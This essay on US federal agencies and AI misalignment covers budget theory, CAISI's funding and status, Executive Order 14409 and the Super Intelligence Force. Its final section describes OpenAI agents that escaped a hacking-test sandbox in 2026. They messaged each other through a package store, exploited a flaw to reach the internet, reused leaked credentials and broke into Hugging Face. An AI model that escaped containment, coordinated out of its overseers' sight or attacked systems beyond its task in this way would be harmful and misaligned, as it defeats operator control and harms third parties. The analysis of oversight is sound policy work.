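William Niskanen, an economist who had worked as a Pentagon analyst, thought agencies had more bargaining power than the legislatures that fund them. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he argued that an agency head's salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with the agency's budget, so the head will try to make the budget as large as possible. In his model, the legislature knows how much it values the agency's output but not what that output costs. The agency can therefore offer a set amount of output for a set budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject.

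Suppose the legislature will pay B = aQ − bQ² for a quantity Q, and that Q costs C = cQ + dQ². The best quantity for the public is the one at which an extra unit is worth just what it costs, which is (a − c)/2(b + d). The bureau keeps going until its whole budget only just covers its whole cost, at (a − c)/(b + d). It produces twice the best quantity and uses up the entire surplus on units that cost more than they are worth. (The legislature may lose interest in further output before that point, in which case the excess is smaller.)

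Niskanen's theory predicts that a bureau head who wants a bigger budget will welcome any task that comes with money, including work on misalignment, and will exaggerate the danger to get it. Under this theory, the neglect of that work would begin with Congress, which pays for output that its members value and can see.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials care so much about the total budget. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he divided an agency's money into parts. The core budget covers its own staff and running costs. The bureau budget adds payments to private firms and individuals, and the programme budget adds money passed to other public bodies. Officials benefit from the core budget and perhaps from contacts with contractors, but they gain little from money the agency passes on to other bodies. Senior officials, who would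 have to fight for an increase, are already well paid. Dunleavy thought they would rather do interesting work in a small, expert unit close to political power, and would reshape their bureaus to get it by handing routine tasks to others. Britain's experience after 1988 is consistent with this. Ministers began moving most civil servants into separate executive agencies, and senior officials put up little resistance.

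CAISI has struggled to keep a director, which does not fit Dunleavy's theory well. The officials he describes would probably enjoy working in a small unit that examines the world's most advanced AI models, and would be less keen on inspecting data centres or answering an emergency line at night. "You have to be a missionary to do this job," an AI policy expert told Gold. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that pay was to blame, FedScoop reported, because people who can test frontier models earn much more in industry.

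Studies of officials give Niskanen limited support. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that growth in a federal agency did little for its employees' salaries. André Blais and Stéphane Dion's collection *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) concluded that bureaus usually ask for more money, but that the personal rewards for getting it are modest. Niskanen wrote in the same book that officials are more likely to pursue the discretionary part of a budget, the money left after they have produced what the legislature expects. Julie Dolan (2002) surveyed senior federal executives and found that in most policy areas they wanted less spending than the general public did.

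Federal pay rules help explain these results. NIST estimated the cost of the most senior of CAISI's proposed posts at $169,279 a year, and a director whose unit's budget grew from $11 million to $27 million would get no automatic raise. Personal gain is therefore a weak explanation for why officials would ignore misalignment, and credit is a more plausible one. An official who can show results keeps the unit's base budget, recruits better people and is heard in the next year's budget discussions.

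### An illustrative choice between two programmes

This example uses invented numbers. An official who expects to stay in post for three years has $100 million to spend on one of two programmes. The first buys AI software that makes military supply depots more efficient. It yields $150 million of benefit, which has an 80 per cent chance of becoming visible before the official leaves. The second develops ways to keep AI agents under their operators' control. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an agent escapes and causes a $100 billion loss. The programme cuts that chance to 0.9 per cent.

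The reduction is worth 0.1 per cent of $100 billion, which is $100 million a year, or $300 million over the three years. Nobody can observe this benefit, because it is a disaster that does not happen.

| | Depot software | Agent control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100m | $100m |
| Benefit over three years | $150m | $300m |
| Chance that it becomes visible in time | 80% | 0% |
| Benefit the official can expect to show | $120m | $0 |
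| Net benefit to the country | $50m | $200m |
| Net benefit the official can show | $20m | −$100m |

The control programme is worth $150 million more to the country than the software. But an official who wants credit would choose the software, and might do so in good faith, because the official can point to its results.

Experience would not correct the choice, because three years would probably pass without a disaster either way. The chance of that is 97.0 per cent without the control programme and 97.3 per cent with it. It would take tens of thousands of years of records to tell a 1 per cent yearly risk from a 0.9 per cent one by counting disasters. Starting the programme also creates someone to blame. Its head would have to explain any disaster that happened despite it, and the chance of one within three years is about 2.7 per cent.

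Now suppose Congress gives the control programme its own $100 million appropriation, which the official may not spend on depot software or anything else. The only alternative to running the programme is to leave the money unspent, so the official gives up nothing by running it, and gains staff. The appropriation gets the programme started, but the official still gets no more credit for running it well than for running it badly.

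A mandatory report to Congress could supply some of that credit if it included observable measures, such as how often agents in tests disobey an order to stop and how long operators take to shut them down. The report would have to make a third of the $300 million believable for the official to cover the cost, and 40 per cent to match the $120 million that the software is expected to show. Congress already orders reports on AI, but for other purposes. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) describes one in which the Treasury must explain how far it uses AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering work and how it could use more. A badly chosen measure could do harm, because officials would work to improve the number, as planners did with blast damage.

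The example assumes that the control programme prevents a tenth of the $3 billion expected loss over three years, as its supporters believe. If it prevents only a twentieth, it is worth $150 million, which is no better than the software. If it prevents less than a thirtieth, it costs more than it saves. An appropriator cannot easily tell which fraction is right, so a sceptical one may be wise to fund the programme whose benefits are less speculative.

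Evidence from disaster spending supports this argument. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, although the pair estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Nuclear deterrence is a harder case for the argument, because Congress has funded it generously for decades even though nobody can observe the wars it prevents. However, deterrence comes with submarines, missiles and shipyards, which people can see and some of which employ constituents. A programme with an invisible benefit can therefore still get funding if it also has contractors and a visible product.

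### What the current figures count

| Item | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, present funding | $10 million a year (ABC News); under $15 million (Gold) | Everything the unit does; roughly 30 staff, according to Gold |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request | $27 million (NIST); $28 million (Gates and Szakal) | A request that Congress has not enacted |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2027 request for new technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | A separate one-time package, including $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure |
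| National Intelligence Program, fiscal 2026 | $78.1 billion | All the programme's work, published as a total |
| CISA staff | Down by about a third | Losses over roughly a year to June 2026 |

The two figures for CAISI's present funding are compatible, since the $10 million matches the ceiling that Congress set for fiscal 2026 and CNN gave only an upper limit. NIST's base of $11 million also falls between them. The unit, which the government renamed CAISSI in the autumn, has probably not grown since. Congress had passed no regular spending bill when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law is in force until 11 December, and such laws generally hold programmes near the previous year's level. According to AP, CAISI has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

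The Pentagon's figure comes from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration wants to get the $102.5 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Congress may approve a quite different sum. The Senate's appropriators want to move some of the wider package into the regular defence bill, including an extra $3 billion for the group that develops and buys drones.

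The $46 billion sought for AI infrastructure is about 1,700 times the $27 million that NIST requested for CAISI. The ratio doesn't mean much, because data centres cost far more than salaries, and the Pentagon would be buying equipment that lasts for years while CAISI pays its staff annually. Some of the new computers could also run safety tests. CAISI spends an unknown share of its money on misalignment, and its budget justification suggests that cyber and biological misuse take priority. A better comparison would be the share of each agency's AI spending that goes on finding out whether systems stay under control, but no agency publishes it. The intelligence agencies are the extreme case, since ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives only totals, and a classified programme on misalignment could exist within those totals.

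CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of power grids and other vital systems. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and was on its third acting director. This staffing figure cannot be compared directly with budgets in dollars. The departures leave fewer people to defend government networks against an AI agent that breaks in, but they do not show that Washington neglects misalignment in particular, because CISA works on cyber defence and the administration has cut staff in many agencies.

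### Federal money for AI control

One federal programme addresses loss of control. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan called for research on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by DARPA with CAISI and the NSF. Interpretability is the study of how a model reaches its outputs, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the resulting programme on 1 June, with 15 research challenges for university-led teams. One aim of the control research is to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

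That is very close to the problem discussed here, and it disproves the strongest form of the thesis, that no agency gets anything for working on this problem. The challenges also came partly from the agencies, since according to DARPA (2026) they draw on a workshop held that January with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen agencies.

The programme is still new. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses from universities. In late August the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-advice site, put each project at $750,000 to $3 million. If that is right, funding one $3 million project for each of the 15 challenges would cost $45 million across all three subjects.

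DARPA presents the research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI and close a "mission-ready AI gap". It argues that agencies hold back from using AI they cannot trust, so better control would lead to more use. This argument is reasonable and gives control research support from people who mainly want capability, but it applies only to failures that would deter a buyer. A model that behaved well in every product but was hard to control inside its developer's laboratory would not slow adoption.

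The budget request for CAISI is weaker evidence against the thesis. If Congress grants the full $27 million, CAISI's budget will more than double in a year when nearly every budget around it shrank. CAISI's staff may well use some of the increase to study misalignment, but NIST did not give that as a reason for the request.

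## The contest over who tests frontier models, 2023 to 2026

CAISI's budget hardly changed after 2024, but its early access to frontier models became far more valuable. An agency that tests a model before release learns what attackers may soon be able to do with it and has regular contact with the companies that build such models. The work attracted little competition for two years, but in the spring of 2026 several agencies wanted part of it.

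### A tester inside Commerce

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety in Britain. She placed it in NIST, which is not a regulator, so the institute could only ask developers for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer.

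Biden's memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, but other agencies held much of the knowledge that the tests required. NIST's staff cannot judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons, for example, without help from nuclear weapons experts. On 20 November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The other members were the Pentagon, including the NSA and its chief AI office; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the health department, including the National Institutes of Health.

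Under this arrangement, the institute got access to expertise and classified facilities, and the other agencies could study new models without negotiating with the companies. The taskforce's announced fields were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, "and more". Each named field already had an agency responsible for it. Loss of control, which had no such agency, was not named, although "and more" could include it.

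Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's future was uncertain that summer. According to Horizon, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could run the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

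CAISI kept its agreements with the companies and continued to chair TRAINS, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. But the change narrowed CAISI's job to demonstrable risks. That gave it less reason to study loss of control, which in June 2025 was still mostly a prediction. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack.

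### The announcement that CAISI deleted

The Treasury became involved because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The department had done little on AI policy before, but it is responsible for the security of the banking system, and a model that finds flaws in software can find them in banks' software. Horizon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned technology executives about the security of their models.

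Miles's law predicts Bessent's interest fairly well, though his personal standing also mattered. Amazon brought him its concerns about Anthropic's safety even though he did not oversee AI testing, according to Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One of Axios's sources said the private sector trusted him "as a sober actor".

By early May the White House was planning a review process of its own. On 4 May, Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed that officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. A White House official said any announcement would come directly from the president. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become "a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

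The same day, CAISI announced that it had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so it now had access to models from all the leading American developers. A few days later it deleted the announcement. Gold reports that the White House had asked it to do so because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

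The deletion could have an innocent explanation, since a president's staff often stop an agency from getting ahead of him, but that doesn't explain why CAISI had to miss the meetings. The government's most experienced testers of frontier models could not join other officials' discussions of how to test those models. CAISI also still chaired, at least on paper, a taskforce of more than ten agencies.

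CAISI was in a poor position to object. It got a new director in April and lost him within days, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. A small unit in a large department depends on its director to get it into meetings, and through most of 2026 CAISI's directors did not stay long enough to do so. But CAISI kept its agreements, which much of the industry still cited in August as a reason to make it the government's point of contact.

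### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting. The order gives the office's head a consulting role at nearly every step. Horizon cites reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pushed for a voluntary scheme and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version of the order.

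| Clause | Who leads | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise cyber defence of military and intelligence systems | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Prioritise cyber defence of the Pentagon's systems | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives for civilian networks, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | 2 July |
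| 2(d) | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | 2 July |
| 2(e) | OMB | Look for existing grant money for detecting flaws with AI | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities | 1 August |
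| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 1 August |
| 4 | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

Commerce does not lead any of these tasks. Under section 3(a), Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST. The Director of the NSA then decides which models qualify, in consultation with a shorter list of officials that does not include Commerce. The order does not mention CAISI.

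When a company joins the scheme with a nearly finished model, the government measures how well the model finds and exploits software flaws. If the NSA's director designates it a covered model, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as power grid operators. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the early access is meant to let the partners repair their systems before attackers get anything similar. A high score gives the government no right to delay the release. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or advance clearance of any model.

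The benchmark is relevant to loss of control because a model that can break into computers is harder to contain. But a model that attacks only the targets in its instructions could get the same score as one that also attacks the computer that records its score. Testers can tell them apart only by watching what each model does without being asked, which Trump did not order anyone to do.

Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collected reactions from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on the day of the signing. Theo Bearman wanted the government, when deciding which models to cover, to consider whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or speed up AI research on its own. Joe O'Brien raised the problem of models that a company keeps for its own research and never releases. A developer can ask the government to assess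 a model still under development, but the 30 days of access run up to the date the company plans to share the model, and a purely internal model has no such date.

The order also provided no funding. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse, which is a new duty for the department. In the same briefing, the service warned that the review could miss important models if major developers do not take part or if the government defines covered models narrowly.

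The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, on schedule, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August. At the briefing, officials said they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that other firms might not join the framework because they knew too little about it. Later that month, people inside the AI companies were still unsure which types of model the review would cover, according to Gold.

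### Commerce returns through export controls

In early June the order gave the main roles to agencies other than Commerce. The NSA would designate models, Treasury would run the clearinghouse, and CISA would help to build the benchmark. But the order also preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and section 3(c) limits only section 3. Within about ten days, Commerce, under Lutnick, had imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Axios described the result as in effect a licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories, although Trump had refused days earlier to create a licence for new models.

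Lutnick's position improved at once. He had reportedly been out of favour, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his own department's jurisdiction. He was now leading meetings at the G7 summit on wider access to advanced models and standing beside Trump at a press conference. CAISI's Chris Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June, so the unit had regained some outside contact.

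Meanwhile, another dispute had grown worse. Anonymous sources told Axios that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in the government's response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. A White House spokesperson replied that the two men were working closely together. The sources may have been taking sides, but the dispute resembles the one between the CIA and the Air Force over the U-2 flight. Cyber defence is the whole purpose of Cairncross's office, and Bessent was doing it on behalf of the banks.

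### The NSA or a civilian agency

By August the press was reporting an open dispute among officials over who should test frontier models. Some in the administration wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others defended CAISI, or suggested moving it to another department or into the White House.

The NSA has some of the government's best cybersecurity experts, who know which flaws and methods of attack are dangerous in practice. Its director is responsible for the security of classified and military networks, and its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. Companies also cannot train a model to do well on a classified benchmark, because they have never seen the questions.

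Sources told Gold that CAISI's supporters argued that only CAISI had the right staff for the work, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. OpenAI and others in the industry have also publicly argued for a civilian agency. A company's engineers usually need to know exactly how a model failed before they can fix it, and many of them have no security clearance. Outside researchers would find it even harder to check the results.

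An intelligence agency may also have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Section 3(b) allows the government to limit how it uses the models it receives, but the companies have to trust the government to follow those limits. The industry's preference for CAISI is also self-interested. CAISI works by agreement, cannot stop a release and has few staff, so a company might prefer it as a tester regardless of its merits.

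Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that some of the work has to stay in government because only officials can properly test whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. He was arguing for CAISI, but his point applies at least as well to the NSA, whose staff know the secrets. TRAINS was already a compromise in 2024, in which a civilian unit dealt with the companies and the security agencies contributed what they knew.

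In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An intelligence agency can be expected to want wide access, and the NSA was already responsible for judging which models were dangerous in cyberspace, which more access would help it do. More access would also be useful for studying misalignment, but the request is not evidence that the agency wanted responsibility for models that escape their developers' control.

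### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That order probably explains CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

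On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

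None of the four people Trump chose comes from Commerce, Treasury or Homeland Security, the three departments that had done most of the civilian work on AI since April. His choices include an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official. He described the task as coordinating the government "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). He had called warnings about AI a "hoax".

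The White House did not publish the charter at first, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained copies. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report on the charter, lists the force's subjects as biosecurity, water supplies, financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. Most of these, like the fields of TRAINS, are already the responsibility of a department. The force may also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan before the announcement.

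The charter gives the force 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the consequences of overregulation. Vance and Hegseth are members, while Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force formally established itself for 120 days, a term that would end on 12 February 2027. It divided its work among the four leaders, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported:

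- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, a subject on which CISA normally advises.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton leads a working group on the accord together with Cairncross, who thereby regained a share of the work.

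The task force also agreed to look at cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". TRAINS had not named control as a subject, and Executive Order 14409 had left it out. The members handed all three subjects to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will write a report on them. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

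Sacks, a co-chair of the council, will lead the study. The other members include Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well, but several would lose money if the study led to slower development.

Clayton's remarks do not fit Miles's law neatly. He said he expected AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve. Although he now heads American intelligence, he seems to be approaching AI companies much as a financial regulator approaches banks, so his former post at the commission may predict his view better than his present one.

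### What a coordinator without a budget can do

Reports of the charter mention no money for the force, but a coordinator can be useful without it. Clayton can call meetings that officials have to attend, ask two agencies for the same information and compare their answers, and take disputes like the one between Bessent and Cairncross to Wiles. He can also bring a neglected subject to the president's attention, as the force did with model control. These powers work best when agencies already have the people and authority they need but obstruct each other.

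They are less useful when nobody is doing the work. Suppose the February report recommends that the government watch how frontier models behave inside the companies' laboratories, to catch misalignment early. Clayton could ask CAISI, which would have to take some of its few staff off other tests. He could ask the NSA, whose task under the June order is to measure cyber capability. Either agency would have to neglect work it already answers for to do work that somebody else might get the credit or blame for. The companies could also decline to open their laboratories.

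The agencies also could not easily share the cost, because annual spending laws generally forbid them to pool money for an interagency group that Congress has not approved. If the task force closes in February, it will not be able to check whether anyone acted on its advice.

The four leaders bring powers from their own agencies. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton has a large say in the intelligence agencies' budget, though Congress provides that money for intelligence. Ferguson's FTC can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving the public, so it might act against a developer that claimed to have controls it lacked. Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, CNA reported.

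Michael may be the most important of the four for misalignment, because DARPA, which runs the AI Forge research on control, is in his part of the Pentagon. He could direct more of its money to this research without asking any other agency. But DARPA funds research, and somebody else would have to use the results to test companies' models.

Two House Democrats criticised the force for similar reasons. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections. Both have an electoral interest in criticising it, but Trahan's point about durability is hard to dispute because the force has a term of 120 days.

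### CAISI and the White House

CAISI's place changed again while the force was getting started. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

Some observers told the Associated Press that the arrangement, by placing CAISI closer to Trump, could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House had kept CAISI out of meetings in May, and CAISI would now at least have a patron there. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings that displeased the AI industry. ABC News reported that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that the administration was treating model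 safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

The informal reporting line also makes it harder to tell who is answerable, because the White House gained influence over testing in November without taking formal responsibility for it. Formally, CAISI's staff work for the head of NIST, who works for Lutnick. If they warned the White House office about a dangerous model and nothing happened, Lutnick could say the warning never reached him, and the White House could say CAISI belongs to Commerce.

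### Whether any agency asked for misalignment

These disputes were mainly about access to models and cybersecurity. Bessent wanted to protect the banks, Cairncross wanted to stay in charge of cyber policy, and the NSA wanted to see every model. Lutnick gained his influence by deciding who could use two models. Their officials complained about one another to reporters in some detail, but none is on record asking for responsibility for misalignment. An agency could have asked in private or in a classified paper, so the public record can't show that none did.

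CAISI came closest to being a natural candidate. Its former senior technical adviser, Paul Christiano, is a leading alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. Gold reported that Christiano sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that present methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Having employed him, CAISI could have made a strong case for taking on the task. But by the time the July break-in made that case easier to argue, CAISI had no permanent director and was under instructions not to speak to the public. O'Brien, who was outside government at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had urged it in June to hire specialists who could prepare for loss of control.

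The agencies may just have been reacting to the most immediate danger. Horizon attributes the current agencies' prominence to frontier models having transformed cyber security first, and expects other agencies to come forward if AI has a similar effect on biology. On this view, agencies would have sought responsibility for misalignment once it caused a serious incident.

The July break-in, which nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attempt, partly tests this idea. In August officials were still arguing over who should test models, and the NSA was publicly asking for more access. That may be because the incident also looked like an ordinary hack, so a cyber agency could look for the flaws the agents had used without asking why they had attacked. The test is weak, though, because a few weeks is a short time for a government to reassign responsibilities.

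The nearest thing to a federal response came in October, when the force put model control on its agenda and its members assigned the issue to an advisory council. The companies still do the daily work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials from the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce by then how it will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

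This is monitoring for misalignment in nearly the sense researchers use, and the White House now has dates to check it against. The accord is voluntary, though, so a company that misses a date will not have broken any law. The auditors will also work for the companies that hire them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press in November what role government testing would play under such a system.

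## Who would respond if an AI system escaped control

The White House accord leaves the daily monitoring of models to the companies that build them. If that monitoring fails and a model escapes control, someone in government has to learn of it, decide what kind of event it is and arrange to stop it. No American agency has that job, so the event would go to whichever agency handles the danger it most resembles.

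### How American law divides danger

Some laws assign dangers to agencies by who causes them. The CIA and the NSA collect intelligence on foreign powers and face strict limits on watching Americans, while the FBI investigates criminals and foreign spies at home. Other laws assign dangers by the kind of harm. CISA deals with cyber attacks on civilian networks and the health department with outbreaks, while the Energy Department has teams that can find and disable a nuclear device. Congress has also divided the work by sector, with the Treasury looking after the security of banks, and by product, so that one regulator approves medical devices and another can order car recalls.

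Suppose a model that an American company is testing for its own research copies itself to a rented server in Ohio but has not yet done any damage. The intelligence agencies have no foreign target, and the FBI has no obvious suspect because nobody told the model to do it. The model has not touched a bank, a hospital or a federal network, and there is no product to recall because the company never sold it. If the model later shuts down a hospital's computers, the FBI, CISA and the health department will all have reason to act, because they already handle that kind of damage.

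There is a good argument for dividing the work this way. A hospital whose computers have failed needs much the same help whether a criminal, a storm or an AI agent caused the failure, and people who know hospitals will help it more than people who know AI. But agencies that wait for recognisable damage miss the period when a misaligned system is easiest to stop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

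The best test of this arrangement so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the sandbox. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

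The trouble had started in May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents in training runs had tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May one of them left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload a file. Other agents found notes there and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

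OpenAI had two more warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Investigators then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

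The next day agents were on the internet again. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code in 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to such exercises.

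Hugging Face found the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from. It had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to a source in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to investigate further. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and found that OpenAI's agents had collected the same credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI blocked the test that day and told the public on 21 July.

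Outsiders kept finding more incidents. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed part of that episode in August. It acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties published them.

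Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist, objected in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and told the system to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, replied in effect that the agents chose their own target, and called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in such an operation. Both points are correct. The missing safeguards help explain how the agents could attack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

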